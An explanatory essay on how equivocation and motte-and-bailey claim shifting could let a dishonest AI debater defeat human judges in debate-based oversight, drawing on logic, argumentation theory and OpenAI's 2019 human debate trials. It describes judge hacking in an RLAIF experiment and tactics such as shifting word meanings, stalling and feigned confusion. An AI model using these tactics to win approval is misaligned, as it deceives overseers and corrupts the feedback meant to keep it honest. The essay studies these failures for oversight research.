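# Equivocation and shifting claims as a way persuasive AI could defeat human judges

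## AI debate and the problem of a claim with two meanings

Equivocation is using one expression in different senses within an argument that works only if the sense stays the same. People do it in ordinary conversation, often without noticing. Suppose a shopper asks whether a garden spray is safe to use around a dog, and the seller says yes. The shopper's friend has heard of dogs falling ill after walking on treated grass. The seller answers that the spray meets every legal requirement for sale, which is true, and the friend has no reply. The seller then tells the shopper again that the spray is safe, so the dog can go out as soon as the grass is dry.

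The claim that the spray is safe has two readings, or precise meanings that people can reasonably give an ambiguous claim. The weaker reading is that the spray is legal to sell, and the stronger is that it doesn't harm dogs. The seller defended the weaker reading but made the sale because the buyer believed the stronger one. This is claim shifting, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the motte-and-bailey.

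Developers train some AI systems by rewarding them for answers that a person approves of. If shifting between meanings of a claim wins approval, training can reinforce it, even if nobody intended to build a deceptive system. How often this happens is largely unknown, because few studies separate equivocation from persuasion and bad reasoning in general. The risk is clearest in debate, where two AI systems (or human stand-ins) argue for different answers and a less informed judge picks one.

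### How a human verdict becomes a reward

Developers can check some AI work automatically, by running a program's tests or comparing a numerical answer with a key. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) counts such checks among the main drivers of recent AI progress, then describes a task that has none, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many decisions with several plausible options, as well as unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished product directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time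 to check against the client's intentions.

In such cases developers usually rely on human judgement. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model. This process favours true responses only to the extent that the raters do. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that preferences can also reflect length, persuasiveness or agreement with the rater's own views.

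A judge does more damage by endorsing a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. A rater who is misled by the word "safe" therefore makes the model more likely to use the same wording again.

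In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google language model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it according to the verdicts of a weaker AI judge and using the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its share of correct answers fell. The model was judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Double meanings probably played little part in mathematics problems, so this result supports the general mechanism but provides almost no evidence about equivocation itself.

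### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using a second AI to help the judge comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Their game has five steps:

1. Two agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won, under an instruction such as to pick the one who said the most useful true thing.
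5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent learns to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge's verdict is the training reward. In their version, Kenton and colleagues polled the judge eight times on each exchange and gave each debater its share of the votes as a reward, so if the first debater won six votes, it received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

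In the original design, neither agent has to lie, and both may give the same answer. But experimenters usually assign the sides, so that an honest debater argues for the correct answer and a dishonest debater argues for a wrong one. Irving and colleagues explain that if the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would become honest.

Their running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may well change their mind at each turn. The exchange ends when one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind, and the judge never has to survey everything relevant to Alaska and Bali.

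Short turns can be enough because the full case for an answer is a tree of arguments and replies, and a debate follows only one path through it. Each agent has a reason to steer that path towards the other's weakest point. In a two-turn debate on question q, Alice makes a statement x, Bob gives a reply y, and H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge then sides with Alice. Alice can force a win exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that at least one statement available to her survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even though the judge performs only quick checks. Judging a single agent's answers reaches only the class NP, which researchers believe is much smaller.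 Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy for debates with human judges, who are not algorithms and make mistakes.

### Why a lie has to hold still

Debate relies on the 2018 paper's central assumption that it is harder for a debater to keep up a lie than for an opponent to refute it. If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings, and seven years later Shah and colleagues described the question as still a major focus of current work.

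A game from the 2018 paper shows why lying is supposed to be hard in a debate. Two debaters see a photograph that the judge can't see. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and Bob says that it shows a dog. Alice marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green thing is a blade of it. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie forces Bob to invent more details, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to reveal. OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), reports that the honest side tended to win when staff played the game informally. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because a detailed lie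 is hard to construct.

Alice's reply works only if "blade of grass" refers to an actual blade of grass. If Bob had been free to explain that he only meant something narrow and green, she would have refuted a claim he no longer held, and he could have gone back to claiming there was grass, and a dog, in his closing statement. Lying was difficult because he had to invent details, and vagueness also spares him that work.

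Debates about mathematics also depend on claims keeping their meaning. One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting the primes up to some large number. Alice gives a total for the whole range and a total for its lower half, which together imply a total for the upper half. If the total for the whole range is false, the total for at least one half must be false. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number remains for the judge to test. For a range of a billion, this takes about thirty halvings. But if Alice could change what an earlier total covered without being noticed, she could move the error each time Bob narrowed down its location.

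Irving and colleagues therefore expected claims to stay fixed. An agent that switches arguments loses. For example, if Alice answers the case for Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should win. In another example, Alice disputes a proof of several thousand pages by saying where its *first* mistake is. She can't then reject earlier statements, because she has already implied that they are all correct.

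"AI safety via debate" also reports an experiment without language that measured the effect of commitment. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six revealed pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two agents who could see the whole image then took turns choosing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other against it.

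| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest side wins, liar uncommitted | Honest side wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The experimenters were also generous to the committed liar, playing out all nine possible false digits for each image and counting a win if any of them succeeded. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since the uncommitted liar won whenever the judge guessed any wrong digit, while the committed liar needed one particular digit to beat the true one. Still, an uncommitted claim gives an arguer roughly the same advantage, because it leaves more ways to avoid losing.

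Naming an answer in advance constrains a dishonest debater much less in ordinary language. A debater who opens with "the spray is safe" has committed to a sentence but can still choose what it means. If the honest debater spends a turn on the sick dogs, the dishonest one can reply that "safe" meant approved for sale. The honest debater must then either argue about the law, where the dishonest debater is right, or explain that the meaning has changed, which requires the judge to compare two statements made some way apart. Changing the meaning takes almost no effort and refuting the change takes a turn or two, which reverses debate's central assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The rule that switching arguments loses helps only if the judge notices the switch, and a new meaning for the same word is far harder to notice than a change from Bali to Hawaii.

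OpenAI's 2019 debates between people ran into the problem of claims with two meanings. Shah and colleagues describe a broader version, path-dependent lying, in which a dishonest debater calls a proposition true in one line of argument and false in another. They point to cross-examination as one approach, in which a debater must commit to an answer without any memory of the debate so far.

Formal models of debate can fail to capture equivocation because of how they represent statements. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a simple game in which every statement has the form "feature number i of the world has the value x". They left out lies about features, reasoning that an opponent can point out such a lie for the judge to test. This is reasonable here because each statement has only one reading. The model still reproduces incentives to confuse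 the judge and to stall, but it cannot represent a debater who changes the meaning of a claim while keeping its wording.

### Consultancy: the same game without an opponent

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge accepts or rejects it. In some versions the judge may ask questions. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback. The judge is in the same position as the shopper without the friend, with nobody else there to notice that "safe" has changed its meaning.

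Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and consultancy on people who were not experts in the scientific and technological topics discussed. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The researchers required every debater to keep to a coherent line of reasoning, partly to stop debaters from exploiting linguistic ambiguity. They feared that a model defending a false statement would drift towards its opponent's position and express the same content in different words. The result is therefore encouraging for debates in which claims stay fixed, but it leaves open how well judges do when debaters can shift their claims.

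The comparison also depends on who picks the consultant's answer. A consultant assigned an answer it would not endorse may argue badly, which makes debate look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting the model argue for its own solution to coding and logic problems, with or without a critic. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the critic cut the judge's rate of endorsing wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. It brought no benefit in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. An honest debater who objects that a word has changed its meaning also needs the judge to check how the word was used earlier.

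### What counts as defeating a judge

A judge is defeated when a wrong answer wins reliably even though an honest opponent could in principle expose it. A single wrong verdict is not enough, because judges sometimes make mistakes and honest debaters sometimes miss the decisive point.

Training reinforces whatever wins repeatedly. Random errors don't favour any particular tactic over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit a systematic error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explores the assumption that a judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, with nobody knowing which ones. A small ε gives only limited reassurance by itself, because the debaters choose which questions the judge faces, and a dishonest debater would steer towards the ones the judge gets wrong.

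The definition's other half requires that an honest opponent could expose the answer. This separates equivocation from obfuscated arguments, which are so long or complex that neither debater can find the flaw. An honest debater can expose a shifted claim by putting its two uses side by side, but the difficulty is getting a judge to see and accept the comparison in the turns available. Shah and colleagues set a similar standard for debate as a whole, saying that the method fails at its purpose if an honest debater cannot *efficiently* counter bad-faith arguments.

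Evidence that rhetoric sways judges is worrying, but it does not show defeat by this definition. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. Manipulative techniques such as jargon, padding and planted fallacies moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Equivocation was not among the seven kinds of fallacy the researchers planted.

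## How an argument can rest on two readings of one claim

In full, the garden-spray seller's argument runs:

1. The spray is safe.
2. If the spray is safe, the dog can go out on the grass.
3. So the dog can go out on the grass.

The argument has the form "X; if X then Y; so Y", which logicians call modus ponens and hardly anyone disputes. Both premises also seem acceptable, because line 1 is true if "safe" means legal to sell, and line 2 is true if "safe" means harmless to dogs. But no single meaning of "safe" makes both lines true, so they don't support line 3.

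Call the weaker reading X₁ (the spray is legal to sell) and the stronger one X₂ (it doesn't harm dogs). The argument needs one reading that does two jobs:

∃r (Xᵣ is true and Xᵣ implies Y)

The shopper has only this:

∃r (Xᵣ is true) and ∃r (Xᵣ implies Y)

A claim may be true on one reading and support the argument's conclusion on another, even if no single reading does both. Similarly, an office may have someone who speaks Finnish and someone who can drive, but no driver who speaks Finnish.

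Textbook examples of equivocation tend to be easy to spot. Walton (2000), in *New Dialectical Rules For Ambiguity*, repeats one from 1904: every good law deserves obedience, the law of gravitation is a good law, so the law of gravitation deserves obedience. The conclusion is absurd, so readers look for the mistake. They have no such prompt when the conclusion is plausible, and the two senses may be much closer in meaning. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (1998) traces equivocation to polysemy, in which one word has several related senses, as "safe" does. People seldom confuse words that merely share a spelling, such as the bank of a river and the bank that holds money.

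The double meaning can also come from how a sentence is structured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an argument that all bachelors are necessarily unmarried, Adam was a bachelor, and therefore Adam was necessarily unmarried. The premise about all bachelors is true if it means that nobody counts as a bachelor unless he is unmarried. But the conclusion follows only if the premise means that no bachelor could have married, which is false.

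In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis describes the same error in another form. Someone accepts "A or B" because it is true on one meaning of A, accepts "not A" because it is true on another, and concludes B, which may be plainly false. "A or B" amounts to "if not A, then B", so this is the spray argument with "not A" in place of X. Lewis doesn't blame ordinary logic, since a valid argument still preserves truth as long as every ambiguous expression keeps one meaning throughout.

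Teachers of logic therefore tell students to remove all ambiguity before they start reasoning. A pessimist will reply that nobody can do this, because almost every word is somewhat vague. Lewis thinks it is often enough for each statement to be true on all its remaining readings, or false on all of them. The shopper needn't decide whether "harmless" rules out a mild itch if the spray doesn't cause one. Lewis has no firm view on whether people can always get this far. If they can't, he sees some use for a weaker logic that doesn't allow inferring B from "A or B" and "not A".

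A Dutch court case shows that both readings can be reasonable. A judge had suspended the driving licence of a man known as W.B. One evening, after some beer, W.B. wanted to move his car to a safer place, so with the engine running he walked beside it and pushed it towards a car park. The police arrested him. In *Ambiguity in a Dialectical Perspective* (2001), Jan Albert van Laar imagines W.B.'s lawyer arguing that W.B. did not drive, and that the court can convict him only if he did.

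| Sense of "drive" | "W.B. did not drive" | "The court can convict W.B. only if he drove" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
| Wide | Judge rejects | Judge accepts |

Van Laar's definition of equivocation fits this table. The opponent can distinguish several readings of the argument and accepts the reasons on one reading and the step to the conclusion on another, but the argument fails on any single reading. Van Laar borrows Walton's phrase that it has "either bite or bearing, but not both". Because the definition depends on what a particular opponent will accept, the lawyer can equivocate without meaning to. He may have expected the judge to apply the strict sense throughout.

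### An illustration with numbers

Mixing readings also distorts degrees of confidence. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Probability that X is true | Probability of Y if X is true | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1: legal to sell | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Reading 2: harmless to dogs | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Each premise on its best reading | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 0.90 |

A judge who accepts each premise because it has some sensible reading will be about 90% confident in the conclusion. If the judge instead uses the same reading for both premises, their confidence will be 9.5%, whichever reading they use. Being unsure which reading the speaker meant doesn't help the argument, because any weighted average of 0.095 and 0.095 is 0.095.

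The figure of 0.095 is the probability that X₁ and Y are both true. Y could also be true for some unrelated reason when X₁ is false, but X₁ is false with a probability of only 0.05, so the probability of Y can't exceed 0.095 + 0.05 = 0.145. The judge who mixed the readings is therefore at least six times too confident.

The damage depends on the easier-to-defend reading giving less support. If reading 2 had a 0.90 chance of being true, it would give 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 by itself. Mixing in reading 1 would add less than five percentage points, so the same ambiguity would hardly matter.

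People can make this kind of mistake even when they check each statement carefully. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never noticed the contradiction because he relied on different beliefs in different situations. His example concerns inconsistent beliefs rather than double meanings, but a judge who approves line 1 early in a discussion and line 2 much later could make a similar mistake.

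### Shackel's motte-and-bailey

Shackel (2005) thought that critics had repeatedly refuted postmodernist doctrines about truth and reason without getting rid of them. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, he wanted to name the manoeuvres that let these doctrines survive.

His image is a medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land protected only by a ditch, and the motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but very hard to capture. The owners live in the bailey, retreat to the motte under heavy attack and come back out when the attackers give up. In argument, the bailey is the claim a speaker wants people to accept, and the motte is a duller claim the speaker can defend.

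Shackel's simplest case is the *troll's truism*, a single ambiguous statement whose trivially true reading makes its exciting but false reading seem credible. He mentions *The Social Construction of Reality*, in which Berger and Luckmann explain early on that they mean the construction of beliefs about reality. A *motte-and-bailey doctrine* may be an entire theory, with a core of dull, defensible claims surrounded by exciting ones.

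An *equivocating fulcrum* is a term that an author has given two meanings, so that many later arguments can depend on the ambiguity. Shackel's main example is Michel Foucault's use of "truth". Foucault made striking statements about truth and power, but also wrote that "truth" means a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel substitutes this definition for the word throughout a passage, the striking statements become ordinary remarks about institutions.

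He then tries the other reading, on which Foucault is offering a theory of truth itself:

1. According to the theory, a belief is true if and only if society produces it in the right way.
2. Any acceptable theory of truth must allow that "The sun revolves around the earth" is true if and only if the sun revolves around the earth.
3. Ancient society did produce that belief.
4. So the sun revolved around the earth.

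Foucault's claim about truth leads to an absurdity if it is read as a theory, and to nothing surprising if it is read as a definition. The passage's appeal depends on readers not choosing between the two readings. Shackel finds fourteen references to truth in one short extract, and assigns eight to Foucault's sense, three to the ordinary sense and three to both.

An author has to prepare readers for such an obvious redefinition. According to Shackel, the author first uses the word in the new sense, then presents that sense as a deeper insight into the old one, and finally writes sentences that readers can take either way. Other writers can then adopt the term. Shackel finds a subtler fulcrum in Jean-François Lyotard's use of "legitimating" knowledge, which conflates the question of what knowledge is with the question of why anyone should want it.

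In 2014 Shackel returned to the motte-and-bailey doctrine on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, because people had started to call it a fallacy or a kind of strategic equivocation. He wrote that it is strictly not a fallacy, because a fallacy is a bad argument and a doctrine is a body of propositions. It is also not strictly equivocation, because moving from the bailey to the motte doesn't generally involve giving the same words a new meaning. The doctrine does provide an opportunity for bad arguments, the crudest of which has the form "Motte, therefore Bailey".

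By then the term had a much wider audience, largely thanks to the blogger Scott Alexander. His Slate Star Codex post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) describes someone who makes a bold claim, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, says they meant that all along, and returns to the bold claim when the argument is over. Most people now use "motte-and-bailey" for this manoeuvre, which is claim shifting.

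Alexander's examples also support Shackel's point about words. Some people equivocate on "singularity". They predict one with certainty because the word only means a time of unimaginably different technology, but elsewhere they use it for a specific scenario of runaway machine intelligence. A seller of quack medicine who promises to cure cancer and then, when challenged, says that patients need hope has shifted claims without using any word in two senses. Checking definitions would expose the singularity argument but could easily miss the quack's.

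### What looks like shifting but isn't

Suppose the spray seller answers the friend, "I only meant that it's legal to sell. I don't know what it does to dogs." The seller has honestly clarified the claim, and the shopper can see that it no longer supports the advice to let the dog out. A seller who says "I told you it was harmless, and I was wrong" openly retracts the claim. Both sellers move to a weaker position, as a claim shifter does, but they stop drawing a conclusion from the stronger one.

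Someone who retreats to a weaker claim can legitimately return to the stronger one if they have new support for it. For example, the seller might look up a veterinary trial and use it to argue that the spray is harmless after all. In claim shifting, the person returns to the stronger claim with only their defence of the weaker one.

Much vagueness is harmless. The seller advised waiting until the grass is dry, and nobody can say exactly when damp grass becomes dry. If the advice is equally good on every reasonable reading of "dry", asking for a definition wastes time. An ambiguity can also be disastrous without being equivocation. Walton cites the 1977 collision of two passenger jets at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. One pilot had radioed "We are now at takeoff", meaning that the plane was lifting off, but the controller took this to mean that it was waiting on the runway. This wasn't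 equivocation, because the pilot wasn't arguing for anything.

Straw-manning is harder to separate from claim shifting, because the speaker can respond the same way in both cases. If the friend attacks the seller for claiming that a dog could drink the spray, the seller might protest that "safe" only meant safe to walk on, which sounds like a retreat. But if the seller never claimed or relied on anything stronger, the fault is the friend's. Alexander describes a related tactic, weak-manning, in which the critic attacks a claim that someone holds but few others on that side would accept. He calls it the mirror image of the motte-and-bailey, because the critic swaps in a claim that is easier to attack, while the claim shifter swaps in one that is easier to defend. People who know both terms can accuse each other indefinitely. His remedy is to drop the disputed word and argue about a specific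 proposition.

### The rules a speaker breaks

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument associated with Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, treats a discussion as a procedure for resolving a difference of opinion, and counts any move that hinders the resolution as a fallacy. *Evaluating Unclarity In Judicial Decisions* (2002) sets out the theory's usage rule, which requires speakers to avoid wording that is "insufficiently clear or confusingly ambiguous" and to interpret the other side as carefully and accurately as possible. Someone who shifts between readings of a claim breaks the first requirement, and someone who straw-mans an opponent breaks the second, even if they don't do it deliberately.

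Taken literally, the ban on confusing wording is hard to follow. Walton regards ambiguity as a constant feature of ordinary language and not as wrong in itself. He offers ten rules for critics who have to interpret an ambiguous text, often without being able to ask the author. One rule is to presume that a term keeps the same meaning each time it occurs, and another is to prefer any meaning the author has already defined. An equivocating speaker relies on the audience to presume that a term's meaning stays the same, while quietly changing it.

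Other rules on Walton's list could make the problem worse. He asks critics to prefer interpretations that make sense of a text and avoid contradiction, in line with the principle of charity. A reader who does this sentence by sentence will take "safe" to mean legal in line 1 and harmless in line 2, and arrive at the inflated figure of 0.90. Walton lets the presumption of constant meaning give way when it conflicts with making sense of the text, so his rules don't clearly prevent this. Readers can avoid it by applying charity to the whole argument and looking for the single reading that makes it strongest.

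Van Laar offers a procedure for cases where the two sides can talk to each other. He compares discussion to football, in which a nasty tackle is an offence but still part of the game, while putting a second ball on the pitch is no longer football. Using an ambiguous sentence is like the tackle. Speakers can't always predict how others will understand them, so the discussion should be able to continue:

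1. The critic identifies the sentence and lists precise wordings for its possible readings.
2. If the speaker doubts that the sentence can have those readings, the two sides check them against ordinary usage, and the critic gets the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.
3. The speaker restates the whole argument, with a precise wording wherever the ambiguous sentence occurred. The speaker may propose different readings from the critic's.
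4. Until the critic withdraws the objection, the speaker may not assert the original sentence again. Doing so is like bringing on the second ball.

Van Laar's formal version also keeps a simple commitment record, which lists what each side has asserted. Restating the whole argument exposes an equivocation. If the seller only has to explain "safe" in line 1, "legal to sell" is an acceptable answer. But if the seller has to restate both lines, the argument becomes "The spray is legal to sell; if the spray doesn't harm dogs, the dog can go out", and the first line clearly doesn't meet the condition in the second.

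The critic can make a more serious accusation, that the argument fails on every reading. The critic must then win the discussion, and must withdraw the charge if the speaker argues successfully using one of the readings. Van Laar keeps the two objections separate because a critic may need to ask what a sentence means without predicting who will win.

### Objections to the charge

Accusing someone of claim shifting can itself be a rhetorical tactic. In *Commentary on Shackel*, a reply to an earlier conference paper of Shackel's, the rhetoric scholar Randy Harris (2003) objected that a critic can use the label to avoid seriously contesting the opponent's position, and may then be just as guilty as the person retreating. Shackel's later paper gives this objection some support. In it, Shackel presents his terms as additions to "a vocabulary of dismissal" and uses a few examples to declare postmodernism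 as a whole a motte-and-bailey doctrine. He admits that this is a rather large claim, and he does not have time to defend it.

Shackel also calls the diagnosis "invariably fatal" to a doctrine, which is too strong. Most serious theories have a well-supported core and more speculative claims around it, and it is sensible for researchers to defend the core more confidently than the rest. Opponents have a legitimate complaint only if the researchers present support for the core as support for the speculative claims.

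A charge of equivocation can be very hard to settle, even when the accuser argues it carefully. Walton discusses María Frápolli's claim that the philosopher Saul Kripke repeatedly equivocated on words such as "necessary". She concluded that his theses were either "new and revolutionary but false, or else bland and trivial but true". She based this on how he used each term across his writings and on the terms' traditional meanings, but philosophers often give old words new technical definitions. Walton notes that a philosopher accused of this can deny that there is any real ambiguity, or accept that there is and deny that the argument depends on it. Van Laar is therefore right to require the accuser to show which step of the argument needs which sense of the word. He also counts a groundless accusation of ambiguity as a fault, since it sidetracks the discussion and may end it too early.

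Another objection is that different people may be making the two claims. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes a hypothetical online argument in which three people defend a bold claim, four defend a modest one, and five defend slight variations on the two. A critic who refutes the bold claim immediately hears from someone defending the modest one. This feels like claim shifting, but nobody has changed position and there may be no strategy behind it. The post offers no solution.

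Shackel argues in Practical Ethics that a motte-and-bailey can be spread across several people, because it isn't a fallacy, which would have to occur within a single argument. People who profess the same doctrine are open to criticism when some of them advance the bold claim (the bailey) under cover of others who defend the modest one (the motte). This is a reasonable criticism of the doctrine, or of members who knowingly take advantage of the arrangement, but it doesn't justify accusing someone who has only ever made the modest claim. Even when no speaker confuses the two claims, onlookers may come to believe the bold one because of arguments for the modest one.

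A retreat may also be a real change of mind. People sometimes discover under questioning that they have overstated something, and treating every concession as a trick would discourage them from admitting it. Walton would give some weight to a speaker's own account of what they meant, but trust it less if the earlier meaning would now get them into trouble.

Whether the speaker keeps asserting the conclusion after retreating is better evidence of shifting claims than the retreat itself. A seller who has changed their mind about the spray stops telling the shopper to let the dog out. Repeating that advice with only the legal approval to support it is shifting claims, even if the seller sincerely believes they have answered the objection. If the conversation ends right after the retreat, a bystander may be unable to tell whether the seller changed their mind or shifted claims.

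## How ambiguity defeated judges in OpenAI's 2019 debates

A debate judge is often in the same position as that bystander, but still has to pick a winner. In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people and saw dishonest debaters exploit this. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes these debates and is the most direct evidence that equivocation can defeat a judge, though it reports informal trials and gives no success rates.

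People played the debaters because the AI systems of the time couldn't debate in ordinary language. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay from early 2019, had proposed this substitution to test whether honesty is the winning strategy. Barnes and colleagues compare the problem to paying a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. If debate rules can't get honest answers out of a human expert, they will probably also fail with an AI that knows more than its judge.

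The essay also describes an early trial in which the debaters argued about whether P and BPP, two classes of problem in theoretical computer science, are probably equal. The layperson who sat in on the debate misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the layperson was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, the experimenters let a judge ask questions throughout. The confusion in the first debate seems to have been an accident, but a liar would have good reason to cause it on purpose.

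### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

The OpenAI team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles by L. C. Epstein that require careful thought but little mathematics. In one puzzle, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that the judge could see only in short quotations, but they preferred physics partly because the debaters have to use concepts that the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing, as an AI with superhuman knowledge would.

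A good puzzle had to fool attentive judges but not the debaters, and it needed one clearly right answer. The second requirement was surprisingly hard to meet. Several questions looked promising until the researchers wrote the dishonest side's argument and realised that the questions were underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer.

At first, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, or roughly 60 words. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read either nothing or a single explanation of the right or wrong answer. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about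 an hour on them.

The team then set a stricter target. Judges had to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding. The team wanted honesty to have a large and systematic advantage, so beating a baseline by a few points wouldn't have been enough. Checking the new target also took less time than running a statistical comparison. Geoffrey Irving, a team member, later said that this high standard distinguished the experiments from some of those that followed. But the team became convinced that free-text debates wouldn't reach 90%.

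### How dishonest debaters escaped in free text

For debate to work, the honest debater has to direct attention to the flaw in the other side's argument and keep it there. In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often prevent this by ignoring questions, and judges had trouble tracking which objections each side had answered. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating slightly different versions of their best point.

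A dishonest debater could also pretend not to understand. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. Saying yes would probably have hurt the dishonest debater's case, because a bubble of air is an extreme case of uneven density. Instead of answering, the dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant. They also asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities. Barnes and colleagues explain that the dishonest debater was stalling and trying to take control of the debate.

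The request for clarification seemed reasonable, because density can vary within a block of ice whether or not the block's overall density changes. A judge had no good way to tell whether the confusion was real, and the honest debater now had two questions to answer.

Dishonest debaters also gained control of how the judge approached the problem. They broke it down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. If they did this persuasively, the honest debater ended up attacking their account instead of presenting a better one, and tended to do worse. This differs from equivocation because every word can keep its meaning throughout. The team responded by having both debaters present an argument at the same time and then attack each other's.

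In 2021 the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Barnes whether these failures happened because people aren't good enough at following complicated arguments. She thought the difficulty was more fundamental. If two physicists argue about a problem the listener doesn't understand at all, and each says the other has made a mistake, even a careful listener can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. This would explain why able judges failed even when they had an hour. The debaters know which mistake is real, so the rules have to make use of their knowledge.

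### Why narrowing the debate made ambiguity worse

The team turned to recursion, which narrows a debate, round by round, to one disputed part of the argument. By the end of 2019, they were using rules that worked roughly as follows:

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
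3. Each debater concedes or contests the objections to their own argument.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.
5. When nobody contests an objection, or the debate reaches a limit on the number of rounds, the judge decides the final round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

The rules fixed the subject of the next round, so the dishonest debater could no longer change it. But the subject was set by a short sentence, which may have needed the surrounding argument to be clear. Debaters found it very hard to refer precisely to concepts that were new to the judge in 250 characters, or roughly 40 words. The dishonest debater could therefore claim to have meant whatever suited the part of the argument under attack. The team also considered formal styles of argument and making debaters commit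 to claims in advance, but ran into the same problem.

The garden-spray seller would do well under these rules. If the shopper's friend objects to the claim that the spray is safe, the next round is about that claim alone, and the seller can win it by producing the legal approval. The final round decides the whole debate, so the seller also wins the argument about letting the dog out, without having shown that the spray is safe for dogs. The judge can look back at earlier rounds for context but is told to concentrate on the last one, whereas a shopper in an ordinary conversation might remember why the spray's safety had come up.

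### The iceberg example

The team's best example of equivocation came from a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble in it. In *Icebergs in Baths*, the forum user neorich describes the version of the puzzle in Epstein's book. Three baths are full to the brim, each with an iceberg floating in it. The first iceberg contains an air bubble, the second unfrozen water and the third a railway spike. When the icebergs melt, the first two baths stay exactly full and the level in the third falls.

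The University of Illinois' *Floating Ice* (2007) explains that a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water. Melting doesn't change the weight of the ice, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice had filled below the waterline. A bubble of ordinary air makes no practical difference.

The dishonest debater argued that once the air has escaped, the iceberg floats lower, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. This has the same form as the spray argument, with "its displacement increases" in place of "the spray is safe".

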